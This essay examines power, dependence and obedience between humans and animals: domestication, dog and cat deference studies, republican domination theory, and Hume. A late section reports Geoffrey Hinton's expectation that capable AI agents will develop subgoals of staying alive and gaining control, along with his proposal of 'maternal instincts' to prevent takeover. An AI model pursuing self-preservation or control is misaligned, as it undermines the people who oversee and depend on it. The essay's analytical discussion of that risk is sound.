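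People could in principle control something much heavier than themselves, so weight alone does not show that a species has power. But people have tried hard to get rid of some of these species. Houseflies were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT by the late 1940s, only a few years after people began using it widely. Rats in Scotland had become resistant to the poison warfarin by 1958, and bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, still kills around 600,000 people a year.

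Pinker's point that people invent new traps faster than their prey can evolve defences holds for large animals, which breed slowly. A mammoth generation lasted decades, but some bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, so they can evolve resistance to one drug while chemists are still working on the next. Flies and bacteria can evolve resistance to a poison without understanding it, because most of them die and the few that happen to resist it leave descendants.

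Humans have sometimes succeeded in eliminating a disease or pest. They eradicated smallpox by 1980, when an effective vaccine existed and the virus infected only humans. They have also cleared rats from the whole island of South Georgia, where the rats could not escape and no nearby population could replace them. The same knowledge and poisons have achieved much less in cities, where rats have plenty of food.

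### Whether force and cognition can be separated

Force was almost certainly necessary for humans to dominate large animals. People could not have killed mammoths without it, and lions would have no reason to retreat from three men who had never been able to hurt them. But force was not sufficient, since lions have plenty of it and have never reshaped a continent. *Homo erectus* could probably throw for more than a million years but remained little more than another predator.

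Neanderthals and the first 200,000 years of our own species suggest that a large brain was not enough either. It was probably necessary for dominance on the human scale, since no small-brained animal has made a series of new weapons, each better than the last. Cyanobacteria, however, transformed the planet without a brain. Accumulated knowledge and the number of people who shared it seem to have changed at about the right times. People needed brains able to learn that knowledge, which gave them power over large animals mostly by increasing the force they could use. Control of food came later, and it explains more about how people came to keep 59 percent of mammals by weight than about how they came to dominate mammoths.

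Over a few centuries, human brains stay the same while weapons change, so the effects of weapons can be separated from those of intelligence. The bow and the whaling ship both made people more dangerous to other animals without making them more intelligent. Comparing different brains with the same weapon is harder. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that learning to throw a spear takes causal reasoning, since the thrower has to infer what the spear did from how a distant animal behaves. If so, a chimpanzee with a spear would not be as dangerous as a person with one.

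The causes probably cannot be separated over a span of 2 million years, because each affected the others. Key illustrates the problem with a small bone in the palm. By 1.42 million years ago, this bone in *Homo erectus* had a projection that steadies the hand when someone grips a heavy stone tool. People may have needed the projection before they could make large hand-axes, or generations of hand-axe use may have favored those who had it. The same problem applies to spears and brains, and a skull does not show what its owner could work out.

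## Domestic animals that depend on people without obeying them

A dog is usually more obedient than a cat in the same house, although both depend on people for food. People are cleverer and better armed than any animal they keep, so neither advantage explains the difference.

An animal can depend on people without yielding to them or obeying them in ordinary dealings. The word "domestic" suggests both dependence and subordination, but biologists disagree about whether it has to mean either.

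### What makes an animal domestic

In the 18th century, naturalists came to see domestication as human domination of nature. By the late 19th century, the usual test was whether people controlled an animal's breeding, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder gave a milder definition in 2015. She described domestication as a relationship lasting many generations that benefits both species, in which one takes on much of the other's care and reproduction to get a steadier supply of something it wants. Zeder had earlier described three ways it can begin. Some animals, including the ancestors of dogs and cats, came to human settlements for food. People already hunted others, such as goats, and began managing their herds. Much later, people set out to tame animals such as donkeys for particular uses.

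Cats fit Zeder's definition loosely, because most of them have always chosen their own mates. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) drops control from the definition. It calls a population domestic if it has adapted to places that people create and cannot sustain itself anywhere else. About 98 percent of cats belong to populations of this kind. In a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, researchers ran camera traps over 4,000 nights and photographed cats only at farms still in use. In Australia, however, cats live in remote deserts, where they have none of their natural competitors.

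This definition oddly makes dogs and bed bugs domestic but not horses and pigs, as Brookshire (2025) reported for National Geographic. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that a species could become domestic without evolving, just because people had destroyed its natural habitat. Cats illustrate his point, since they need people in Europe but not in Australia. Kohl would keep the older idea of usefulness, so that a population is undergoing domestication if it provides people with something and evolves to provide more of it. Cats are an awkward case for this definition too, because it is not obvious that they catch more mice than their wild ancestors did.

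Biologists still disagree about whether domestication requires one organism to control the other. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 50 published definitions on nine points, including this one. The definition from Lord and colleagues works well for measuring dependence because its test is whether a population could survive without people. It doesn't cover obedience, which needs a separate measure, such as whether an animal follows a person's signal or gives up something the person wants.

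### Four combinations of dependence and obedience

Dependence and obedience can occur together or separately.

| | Depends on people | Can live without people |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly obeys | Pet or working dog | Captured working elephant |
| Mostly does not obey | House cat | Honeyguide, a wild African bird |

The table specifies a pet or working dog because most dogs are neither. Lord and colleagues report that between 76 and 83 percent of dogs live outside direct human control. Many of these dogs eat what people throw away, so they depend on people in general but do not obey any particular person.

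People in Asia have captured wild elephants for thousands of years and trained them to haul logs and carry riders. The elephants learn to respond to their handler's voice, feet and hooked stick. In Myanmar, timber elephants traditionally spend the night in the forest, where they find much of their own food and females often mate with wild bulls. The captured ones had also lived without people before. Harsh training, chains and the handler's daily attention make the elephants obey, but they sometimes kill their handlers. Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues (2018) analysed records of more than 5,000 of these elephants and found that the captured ones died several years younger than those born in captivity.

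The elephant is a problem for any theory in which a bigger human advantage brings more obedience. It is far stronger than a cat and probably more intelligent, so people have less of an advantage over it, yet it obeys them much more. Horses also obey people but can live without them, so Lord and colleagues do not count them as domestic. But people have bred horses for thousands of years, whereas a captured elephant has wild parents.

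The honeyguide eats beeswax but has trouble getting into an occupied nest. It calls to a person and flies from tree to tree towards the bees. The person smokes them out, chops the nest open and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax left behind. Hussein Isack and Heinz-Ulrich Reyer (1989) studied Boran honey hunters in Kenya, who took an average of 8.9 hours to find a nest alone in unfamiliar country and 3.2 hours with a bird. The birds could have got into only about 4 percent of the nests without human help.

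In Mozambique, Yao honey hunters call honeyguides with a trill and a grunt. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) walked through the bush playing recordings of either this call or other sounds. A honeyguide led them on 66 percent of walks with the call and about 33 percent of walks with other sounds. The call also raised their chance of finding a bees' nest from 17 to 54 percent.

The honeyguide responds to a human signal, but this hardly counts as obedience. Nobody feeds or breeds honeyguides, and the bird often starts the exchange. It also eats insects and the wax of abandoned bees' nests, and it survives in places where people have given up honey hunting. People may still have a little leverage over it, since some Hadza hunters in Tanzania burn or bury the wax, reportedly to keep the bird hungry so that it will lead them to another nest.

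### Dogs and wolves raised alike

The Wolf Science Center in Austria hand-raises wolves and dogs in the same way. This helps researchers separate the effects of breeding from those of upbringing, which they cannot do by comparing a pet dog with a wild wolf. Both the wolves and the dogs at the center know people from their first days and rely on them for food.

*Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2019) describes a task that 15 of these wolves and 12 dogs could complete only with a human partner. A rope ran through a tray of food that was out of reach. If the animal and the person pulled opposite ends at the same time, the tray slid forward, but if only one of them pulled, the rope came loose. The partner was a trainer the animal knew well, who did not speak, gesture or look at it. In half of the trials the person arrived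 first and chose an end. If the animal then grabbed that end instead of the free one, the person stopped cooperating and the trial failed.

Seven wolves and seven dogs went on to a version with two trays ten metres apart, and had to finish one before moving to the other.

| | Wolves | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials solved with one tray | 61.5% | 49% |
| Animals that ever took the person's end of the rope | 14 of 15 | 2 of 12 |
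| Trials in which the animal led the way to the second tray | 60% | 35% |
| Trials in which it followed, when the person led | 42% | 70% |

The difference in success was not statistically significant, so wolves can apparently work with people about as well as dogs can, though they do it differently. Range and colleagues propose that dogs came to defer to people during domestication because this avoided fights over food and made living and working together safer.

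The samples are small, and the difference in following was only just significant (p = 0.046). Nobody gave the animals a command, so the experiment measured waiting and yielding, which are only part of obedience. But the wolves and dogs had much the same upbringing, food supply and human partners. These factors cannot easily explain why the wolves took the rope and the dogs left it alone, which makes breeding the most likely cause.

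The wolves also changed, taking the person's end less often in later sessions, probably because they had learned that doing so lost them the person's help and therefore the food. An animal little inclined to defer can still learn to give way to a partner it needs, which fits Emerson's rule that one party's power comes from the other's dependence.

Dogs defer to other dogs as well as to people. For *Testing the myth*, Range, Ritter and Virányi (2015) shut pairs of pack-mates, drawn from nine wolves and eight dogs, in a room with a bowl of meat or a large bone. Among the dogs, the higher-ranking animal made most of the threats and had the food to itself for longer. Low-ranking wolves threatened their partners and kept the food to themselves about as much as high-ranking wolves did. Neither species was very aggressive. Hostile behaviour occurred in 84 of 260 sessions, and most of it was threats,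 such as growling. Dogs were more likely than wolves to chew the same bone together peacefully.

Dogs therefore seem to have a steeper hierarchy than wolves, at least in these packs. A dog that waits for its owner may be treating the owner much as it would treat a high-ranking dog. This differs from the popular idea that people made a fierce animal more tolerant.

### What cats do when people want something

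Researchers have mostly studied cats at home, by recording who approaches whom. In *The Mechanics of Social Interactions Between Cats and Their Owners*, Turner (2021) describes how his team watched women and their cats in 158 households for three days each. The higher a woman's success rate in starting interactions, the less time she and the cat spent interacting overall. They spent more time together when the cat started a larger share of the interactions.

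Turner concludes that the cat determines how long an interaction lasts. He may be right, but nobody controlled who approached first. A cat that is fond of its owner might both approach her more often and stay longer. A second study that Turner describes has the same problem. In that study, people did more than cats to get close, but the two stayed close longer when the cat had come over by itself.

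Cats sometimes comply with people. In homes where the woman more often accepted the cat's approaches, the cat more often accepted hers. Turner calls this a symmetry in the relationship, but the correlation doesn't show that both give way equally often. If three women accept 90, 60 and 30 percent of their cats' approaches, and the cats accept 45, 30 and 15 percent of the women's, the correlation is perfect even though every cat complies at half its owner's rate.

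In *Factors influencing the temporal patterns of dyadic behaviours and interactions*, Wedl, Bauer and colleagues (2011) filmed 40 pairs of owners and cats around feeding time and used software to find sequences of behaviour that recurred more regularly than chance would predict. In one such sequence, the cat stood, the owner spoke to it and the cat meowed. Pairs with more neurotic owners showed fewer of these patterns per minute, and pairs with more active cats showed more complex ones. Both partners seem to influence the exchange, but a recurring sequence does not show which of them is getting its way, because the cat may be demanding food or just answering its owner.

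Cats evidently recognise their owner's voice, even if they do not come when called. *Vocal recognition of owners by domestic cats (Felis catus)* (Saito and Shinozuka, 2013) reports an experiment in which 20 cats heard a series of voices. Fifteen of them reacted less to the third voice than to the first, then more strongly again when they heard their owner. But cats mostly responded to voices by moving their ears and head, not by calling back or moving their tail, and this was just as true when the owner was calling.

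Saito, Shinozuka and colleagues (2019) later found, in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) discriminate their names from other words*, that cats can tell their own names from similar-sounding words, though they often respond with no more than a twitch of the head or ear. The biologist John Bradshaw told BioEd Online, in *Cats know their names*, that cats learn as well as dogs but are less keen to show it. The cats in the first experiment may not have been ignoring their owners, since the voices were recordings and there was no owner in sight to go to. A fair comparison with dogs would also require testing dogs with the same kind of recordings.

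Cats communicate more readily when they want food. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues found that the purr of a cat asking for food contains a high-pitched element similar to a cry. According to Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr*, ten owners recorded their cats and 50 people listened to the recordings. Even people who had never owned a cat judged these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones at the same volume. When McComb and colleagues removed the cry, the purrs sounded less urgent.

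McComb and colleagues suggest that the purr exploits mammals' sensitivity to the cries of their young. But the listeners only rated recordings, so the study did not test whether the purr gets a cat fed sooner. It would presumably not work on someone who had no wish to look after the cat.

The way cats rub against people suggests that they do not treat them as equals. In an interview with Dell'Amore (2014), *What Do Cats Think About Us?*, Bradshaw says that cats behave towards people as they do towards other cats, and that cats do not rub on cats that are inferior to them. The expert in Scientific American's *Your Cat Questions Answered* says that a cat rubbing against someone's legs is treating that person as friendly and "slightly superior", because kittens rub on their mothers, females on males and small cats on bigger ones, and the reverse is rare.

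Adult cats hunt alone, so a higher-ranking cat has little need to direct others. *Cats and owners interact more with each other after a longer duration* says that cats have no ritualised signals of submission like those dogs often use when greeting their owners, probably because cats' ancestors were more solitary. A cat could therefore recognise a person as bigger and higher-ranking and still be no more likely to come when called.

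### How cats came to live with people

Wildcats are usually thought to have moved into the first farming villages of the Near East to hunt mice. Marco De Martino and colleagues (2025) analysed 87 ancient and modern cat genomes and concluded that domestic cats reached Europe only about 2,000 years ago, most likely from North Africa. Europeans had been farming for thousands of years by then, which casts doubt on the usual view that cats spread into Europe with the farmers.

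In China, leopard cats, a wild Asian species, lived around villages before domestic cats did. Yu Han and colleagues (2025) tested the remains of 22 small cats from 14 archaeological sites. Those from about 5,400 years ago until around AD 150 were leopard cats. Domestic cats appeared only in about the eighth century, perhaps with traders on the Silk Road. Leopard cats lived near human settlements for some 3,500 years and are still wild today, so living close to people and their mice was evidently not enough to make a small cat depend on people.

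It is unclear why the African wildcat became domesticated and the leopard cat did not. *Cat Psychology & Domestication*, a review of Bradshaw's book *Cat Sense*, discusses his suggestion that religion made the difference. Egyptian temples bred millions of cats for sacrifice, and cats that could tolerate confinement and each other's company would have done best there. Some must have escaped and passed on these traits. A North African origin is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, and Bradshaw offers it as speculation.

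Michael Montague and colleagues (2014) compared the genes of house cats and wildcats and found signs of selection in house cat genes linked to memory, fear and learning from rewards. If these genes do what the researchers think, house cats evolved to be less afraid of people and quicker to associate them with food, but neither change would make them follow instructions.

### Why dogs obey more than cats

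Dogs and cats live with the same people, so neither human intelligence nor human force explains why dogs are more obedient. If animals obeyed more when people had a larger advantage over them, cats should be the more obedient ones. Dogs have about 530 million neurons in the cerebral cortex and cats about 250 million, and most dogs are also heavier.

Dependence does not explain the difference very well either, since both species need people. A cat that goes outdoors can hunt or find a second household to feed it, which should weaken its owner's control, but indoor cats lack these options and are still not known for being obedient.

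Breeding has better support, because the Austrian wolves and dogs had similar lives but different ancestors, and the dogs yielded more. A study of strays suggests that dogs' attention to people does not depend on training. Debottam Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) pointed at one of two covered bowls in front of 160 stray dogs in Indian cities. About half of the dogs kept away, but roughly 80 percent of those that approached went to the bowl the person pointed at. But these dogs could have learned on the street what pointing means, and they gave up little by going to a bowl that might contain food.

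People have not bred cats for similar behaviour. An expert in *Scientific American* says cats are far more like their wild ancestors than dogs are like wolves. *Cat Psychology & Domestication* puts human control over cat genetics at close to zero, partly because owners neuter the cats they like best.

Ancestry probably matters too. Dogs descend from wolves, which live in packs and coordinate their movements, whereas the cat's ancestors hunted alone. Elephants, which people can train without breeding them, also live in groups. But a pack-living ancestor is not enough, since the Austrian wolves were closer to that ancestor than the dogs and deferred less. It is not always necessary either. Most birds of prey hunt alone, yet falconers have long trained wild-caught ones to return to the glove by controlling how much they eat. Red foxes do not live in packs, but Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed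 ones for tameness in 1959, and by the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters. Tameness makes training much easier, though it is not the same as obedience.

The third possible cause is what people want from the animal. A sheepdog has to respond to signals to do its job, while a cat can catch mice without instructions. For most of their history together, people had little reason to train cats or to prefer kittens from obedient parents. They also had less to fear from a disobedient cat, which weighs about four kilograms, than from a disobedient mastiff, which can kill a child, or an elephant, which can kill almost anyone. The large human advantage in force may have helped cats stay disobedient, because people could tolerate it at little risk.

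These causes are hard to separate, since pack animals are easier to train, trainable animals are more useful, and people breed the useful ones. Two species are too few to tell how much each cause contributes. Training affects even cats, which Bradshaw says can learn what they are not supposed to do. An owner who fed a cat only when it came on command would probably get more obedience, but few owners want obedience enough to let the cat go hungry.

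Usefulness is also the least permanent of the three, as horses found when engines replaced them.

### Whether cats are just a lucky exception

A sceptic could reply that cats are a bad example because people picked them already knowing how well they had done. They could as easily have picked the dodo, which is extinct. Of the more than 6,000 species of mammals, only a few dozen are domestic in the everyday sense, and people eat many of those or put them to work. Very few species get food and medical care from people without doing much in return.

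The wildcat's descendants did well, but looking only at them would give a very misleading idea of what usually happened to the animals that lived around the first farmers of the Near East. A fairer sample would start with all those animals, regardless of how they later fared. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, and the last one died in Poland in 1627. The Syrian wild ass died out in the 1920s, and lions disappeared from the region during the 20th century. Wolves survive, but *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health* puts their number at about 200,000, compared with more than a billion dogs, their domestic descendants.

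Because of this objection, we can't infer from cats that a weaker species can expect to be comfortable. Pet cats would exist whether one species in ten or one in a thousand fared so well, so their existence is almost no evidence of the odds. But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between dogs and cats, because one clear exception, however unusual, is enough to disprove the claim that a cleverer and stronger party always gets obedience from a dependent one. It is a separate question whether a cat that does as it likes is still dominated.

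People have also killed cats in large numbers. *Cat Psychology & Domestication* reports that, besides the sacrifices in Egypt, people killed 200,000 cats during London's plague of 1665 and 1666. Centuries later, a 19-ton shipment of cat mummies reached London, where all but one of the cats were turned into powder.

The European wildcat did worse. It is similar enough to the house cat that the two interbreed, and people have much the same advantage in force and intelligence over both. But wildcats are very hard to tame, even when raised from kittens, and gamekeepers shot and trapped them to protect game birds. Wildcats were gone from England and Wales by the end of the 19th century, a century in which Londoners bought horse meat from street sellers to feed their house cats. Only a small, heavily interbred population of wildcats remains in Scotland.

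## Whether a well-kept animal is still dominated

A house cat can ignore its owner all day and still be in her power. She can have it neutered, keep it indoors, give it away or have it killed. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) lists other things owners usually decide, including where a pet sleeps, what it eats, when it can relieve itself and whether it raises its young. The cat's disobedience may reflect its owner's patience more than its own freedom if it does as it pleases only because she lets it.

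### Power that nobody uses

The best-developed account of unused power comes from republican political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on his master's will no matter how much the master let him do. A kindly master might never beat a slave or even give him an order, but the slave would still do everything by permission. In *Just freedom*, a Prospect interview, Pettit says that people who live under another's thumb are not free, even if the other person is "really nice".

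In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misleading the other party about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but chooses not to. The worker says what he likes, but only because the employer lets him. The worker need not know about this power, but the employer must, because people can't use a power at will if they don't know they have it.

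Domination in this sense is different from risk. Imagine two cats that each have a 1 percent chance of dying this year, one from a disease and the other because its owner may tire of it and have it put down. Only the second cat's risk comes from someone's power over it. Pettit thinks such power is a separate ground for complaint, however unlikely the owner is to use it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable, since any group of strangers could join forces against anyone. Pettit replies that a group that has not formed has no power yet. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer only if each knows that the others would back him. By the same reasoning, a cat's neighbours do not dominate it just because they could form a gang, whereas its owner already has that power and knows it.

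### Applying the definition to a cat

Pettit restricts his theory to people, but most of his definition also fits pets. A cat can choose between the sofa and the garden, but its owner can remove the second option by locking the cat flap. She can also mislead the cat by hiding a pill in its food. She knows she can do these things, and very little stops her. The main British law on pet welfare, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, requires her to take reasonable steps to meet the cat's needs, but it does not forbid her to have a healthy cat neutered or humanely killed. According to *Companions, Captives, Kin* (2024), British vets use the term "Christmas cull" for the common practice of putting down ill and ageing pets to avoid inconvenience over the holidays.

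So the cat is dominated in many of its choices, but it is harder to say whether this wrongs the cat. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. By his test, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A cat can literally look a person in the eye, but Pettit's test is whether it has good reason for fear. In *Some People Are Just As Equal As Others*, the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin (2015) describes a photograph of a cat staring straight at a stranger ten times its size. She thinks the cat considers itself anyone's social equal, and that cats have no idea of rightful authority and obey only out of affection or self-interest. She may be right about how cats see people, but a slave who is defiant is still a slave. A cat may hold its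 owner's gaze partly because it doesn't know what the owner can ask a vet to do.

One could argue that the power is harmless because the cat, unlike a worker who may resent what his employer could have done, will never find out about it. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argues that animals have no intrinsic interest in ultimate control over their lives, because they cannot step back and revise their plans. Healey and Pepper reply that control can matter without a plan. They borrow an example from Seana Shiffrin, who points out that adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even if it is bad for them and unrelated to their larger aims. Healey and Pepper argue that if people have an interest in controlling their bodies and experiences even in such trivial matters, so does any animal that acts on its own preferences.

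This is a good reason not to pick up a cat that wants to be left alone, but a less convincing objection to power that the owner never uses. A cat that spends the afternoon where it likes has the control that Shiffrin describes, even if someone could have shut it in. For a cat, the main harm in unused power seems to be the risk that someone will use it.

### Affection and resistance

In the 1980s the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued that dominance produces a victim, or a pet if it is combined with affection. In his view, affection softens dominance without ending it, and is possible only between unequals. He applied the idea to slaves, court entertainers and bonsai trees. The idea helps explain how someone can love a cat and still have it castrated. However, *Companions, Captives, Kin* objects that Tuan treats the sexual abuse of a Roman slave and the stunting of a tree as the same kind of relationship.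 A tree has no wishes to override, and many owners give a good deal of weight to their pets' wishes.

The philosopher Clare Palmer (2001), in *Taming the Wild Profusion of Existing Things*, argues that many human relations with animals are domination in the sense that the animal is unable to respond. She draws on Michel Foucault, who thought of power as something people exercise over others who can react to it. Thierman (2010), in *Apparatuses of Animality*, explains that Foucault distinguished this from violence, which closes off every possible response. Thierman's own cat makes a fuss when he trims its claws, but an animal in a slaughterhouse has almost no room to respond. Palmer's sense of domination is much narrower than Pettit's. A cat that scratches its way out of the bath has escaped domination for the moment in Palmer's sense, but Pettit's definition applies to it before, during and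 after the bath.

*Power and Animals* (Rodin, 2022) quotes Palmer's example of a cat called Yuri, which shows a problem with judging freedom by resistance. After his owner has him castrated, Yuri stops urinating on the furniture, becomes less aggressive and sits on her lap more often. She can still have him killed if he becomes too expensive or too much trouble. Yuri resists less only because his owner has changed what he wants, so his lower resistance doesn't show that he is freer.

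### Whether dependence is itself wrong

The law professor Gary Francione thinks people should stop keeping pets, however well they treat them, because the animals remain dependent. In Abolitionist Approach's *Pets* (2012), he writes that domestic animals rely on people for everything important in their lives. Most children outgrow such dependence, but a pet stays in what he calls a "netherworld of vulnerability".

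Francione and his colleague Anna Charlton also object that the law treats pets as property. *Pets and Slavery* (2016) replies that pets are not ordinary property, since people may carve up their belongings for fun but would rightly go to prison for doing this to a pet. The law does punish such cruelty, but an owner may still have an unwanted pet killed painlessly.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka start from much the same facts but reach a very different conclusion. In a passage that *Citizenship* (2014) quotes, they point out that domesticated animals live among people and under human government, and that domestication has made them dependent on human care. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), they argue that justice therefore requires people to treat these animals as fellow citizens, which goes beyond compassionate care and basic rights. They compare the animals to people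 with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often express what they want with help from someone who knows them well.

The comparison is a strong reply to Francione, because some people depend on others all their lives, and hardly anyone concludes that such lives are undignified or should not exist. But it does not remove the problem of power. Even if a cat were a citizen, a person would have to work out what it wants, and that person could get it wrong or pretend to have worked it out.

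Healey and Pepper accept that dependence is part of life, but they object to creating it and then using it to justify power. They imagine that Anna pushes a child into a pond for the pleasure of directing the rescue. If she alone knows how to save the child, the bystanders should follow her orders, but she has no right to the power she has engineered. Similarly, people who own pets must look after them, but the pets' needs cannot justify breeding more dependent animals. In an exchange below *Pets and Power* (Healey 2025), Healey agrees that people should still rehome existing animals that would otherwise be much worse off.

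The pond example fits a pedigree cat better than an ordinary one, because people have rarely controlled how ordinary cats breed. But an owner who keeps a healthy cat indoors all its life causes some of its dependence on her.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who have "such inferior strength, both of body and mind" that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concludes that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing in justice, so they would have only our kindness to rely on. They could not own property, because they would have to give up anything we wanted.

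Hume thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People respect each other's property because everyone would suffer if nobody did. But if one party cannot retaliate, the stronger party loses nothing by taking what it likes, and has no use for a rule against it. *Hume on Resentment* explains that justice, for Hume, requires the parties to be roughly equal in their ability to make others feel their resentment. By that standard, an intelligent creature that could not retaliate would have no claim to justice.

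Hume describes the relationship between people and animals as "absolute command" on one side and "servile obedience" on the other. This description fits a pet cat poorly. Its owner may have absolute command, but she often does not use it, and when she does, the cat often does not obey.

Hume's thought experiment suggests that being rational does not protect a species that has no power. But his creatures are weaker in mind as well as body, so the experiment only partly separates reason from force. Perhaps they are helpless because they are not clever enough to find a way to fight back.

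To test this, suppose the creatures reason as well as we do but still have no force. Hume mentions two groups of people who come close. One is American Indians. He says the "great superiority" of Europeans over them tempted the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume called the Indians barbarous, but the two peoples had the same mental abilities. The Europeans still conquered the Indians, with guns and steel and with diseases to which the Indians had little immunity.

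His other example is women. He writes that men acting together have enough force to keep women in a kind of slavery, but that women can usually break up this alliance through charm and persuasion, and so come to share men's rights. This was far too optimistic, since married women in Britain could own little property independently until the late 19th century. Still, women eventually got the law changed by a parliament that only men could elect. People who can reason as well as their rulers can argue with them, find allies among them and withhold things they want. A cat can withhold its company by walking off, but it cannot argue or organise a campaign. Even for people, this kind of influence may take a very long time to work, and it may fail although they are cleverer than their rulers.

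Creatures with great force but little reason could make us feel their resentment, so by Hume's standard they should be better off. Le Guin says that her 12-pound cat, Pard, mostly accepts her rules because he trusts her, is fond of her and is much smaller than she is. She thinks that at 120 pounds he would disobey her far more. She is probably right, but a cat of that weight would be about the size of a puma, and few people let a puma move freely around their home. *Companions, Captives, Kin* cites a 2021 survey of licences that found about 4,000 privately kept dangerous animals in Great Britain, including lions, tigers and elephants. The licences are meant to prevent these animals from escaping and to restrict their movements.

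A tiger's strength makes people careful, but it also gives them a reason to build a stronger cage. The tiger cannot promise to leave people alone if they let it out, so they cannot make a deal with it. Force seems to secure fair treatment more reliably for a party that can credibly promise to hold back in return for something.

### What protects the weaker party

A weaker party is safest from its protector if it can leave. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that dependence is especially dangerous when four conditions hold together: power is unequal, the relationship meets the weaker party's vital needs, the weaker party cannot meet those needs elsewhere, and the stronger party can provide or withhold what it needs at will. Healey and Pepper think that pets meet all four conditions to a high degree. An outdoor cat that a neighbour also feeds is an exception to the third condition,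 but its owner can still put it in a carrier and take it to the vet.

Most pets rely on their owner's goodwill. This arrangement often works well for years, but it can end when the owner loses a job, moves house or has a new partner who is allergic. Pettit illustrates the problem with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her, she would be dominated until the law or custom changed. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people just by being there.

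People disagree about how to treat animals, and some will use force against others on an animal's behalf. Hume's thought experiment leaves this protection out. He calls our compassion the "only check" on our will, as if people always acted together. A cat cannot make its owner feel its resentment, but a neighbour can report the owner for mistreating it, and a court can punish her. The cat's protection then depends on other people's power, not on its own strength or intelligence.

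Animal welfare law gives animals only weak protection against domination. A cat cannot report mistreatment, so someone has to notice that it is suffering and care enough to act. Healey and Pepper argue that most reforms protect pets' welfare while leaving their owners' power intact. A ban on killing healthy pets would remove an important part of that power, though owners would still decide where their pets live and whether they breed.

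The law can also put a well-kept animal in danger. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned several types of dog in Britain, and since 2024 it has been an offence to own an XL bully without a certificate of exemption. Officials decide whether a dog belongs to a banned type by how it looks, not how it behaves, so even a gentle dog with a devoted owner must be killed if they decide it is a banned type and it does not qualify for an exemption.

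Pettit argues that citizens should guard against the danger of state power by controlling the state together, in a way that protects each of them. Pets cannot take part, and Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposal would give them a say only through human representatives. Their legal protection therefore still depends on goodwill, but on the public's rather than one owner's. This is usually safer for pets, because the Animal Welfare Act still applies when an owner loses her temper.

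## Cases in which the less intelligent party influences the more intelligent

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks people will soon depend on AI's goodwill to live well, as pets depend on ours. Because he expects capable AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, he thinks companies should give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it.

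Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had already disputed Hinton's claim that the baby is the only example. In a tweet that Futurism quotes, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. That is true, but leaders can dismiss their staff, and the gap in intelligence between two people is small. Hinton later worded his claim more carefully. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) reports that he looked for "much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things" and found only the baby.

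Hinton still held this idea in 2026. In a talk in Toronto, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In October he told an audience in Tenerife that a superintelligence should be like a mother, not an obedient assistant (Magdaleno, 2026, *KI als Mutter*).

Other possible cases include acacias that keep ants feeding on them, cats that purr for food and honeyguides that lead people to bees' nests. Whether any of these disproves Hinton's claim depends on what "controlled" means.

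### Three meanings of control

One party can change another's behaviour without gaining from it, as a thunderstorm does when it ends a picnic. It can exploit a disposition, which means triggering a response the other already has and benefiting from it, as an angler does with a lure. Or it can direct the other toward its own goals, as a taxi passenger directs a driver. Directing is more flexible than exploiting a disposition, because the driver will turn round if the passenger changes the destination, while an angler can use a lure only to make a fish bite.

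Pathogens have changed human behaviour on a larger scale than any animal has. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters of genetic code and no nervous system, yet by April 2020 governments had told or asked about half the world's people to stay at home. This change did not benefit the virus, since people who stay at home infect fewer others. Coughing is closer to exploitation because, although it clears the airways, it also releases the virus into the air, where others can breathe it in.

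*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, may make infected rats and mice less afraid of cats. This would benefit the parasite, which reproduces sexually only in cats. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald put rats in outdoor pens with different smells in different areas. Uninfected rats avoided the smell of cat, while some infected ones seemed to prefer it. Ajai Vyas and colleagues (2007) found that infected rodents lost much of their aversion to cat urine but kept their other fears, which made the parasite's effect look precise.

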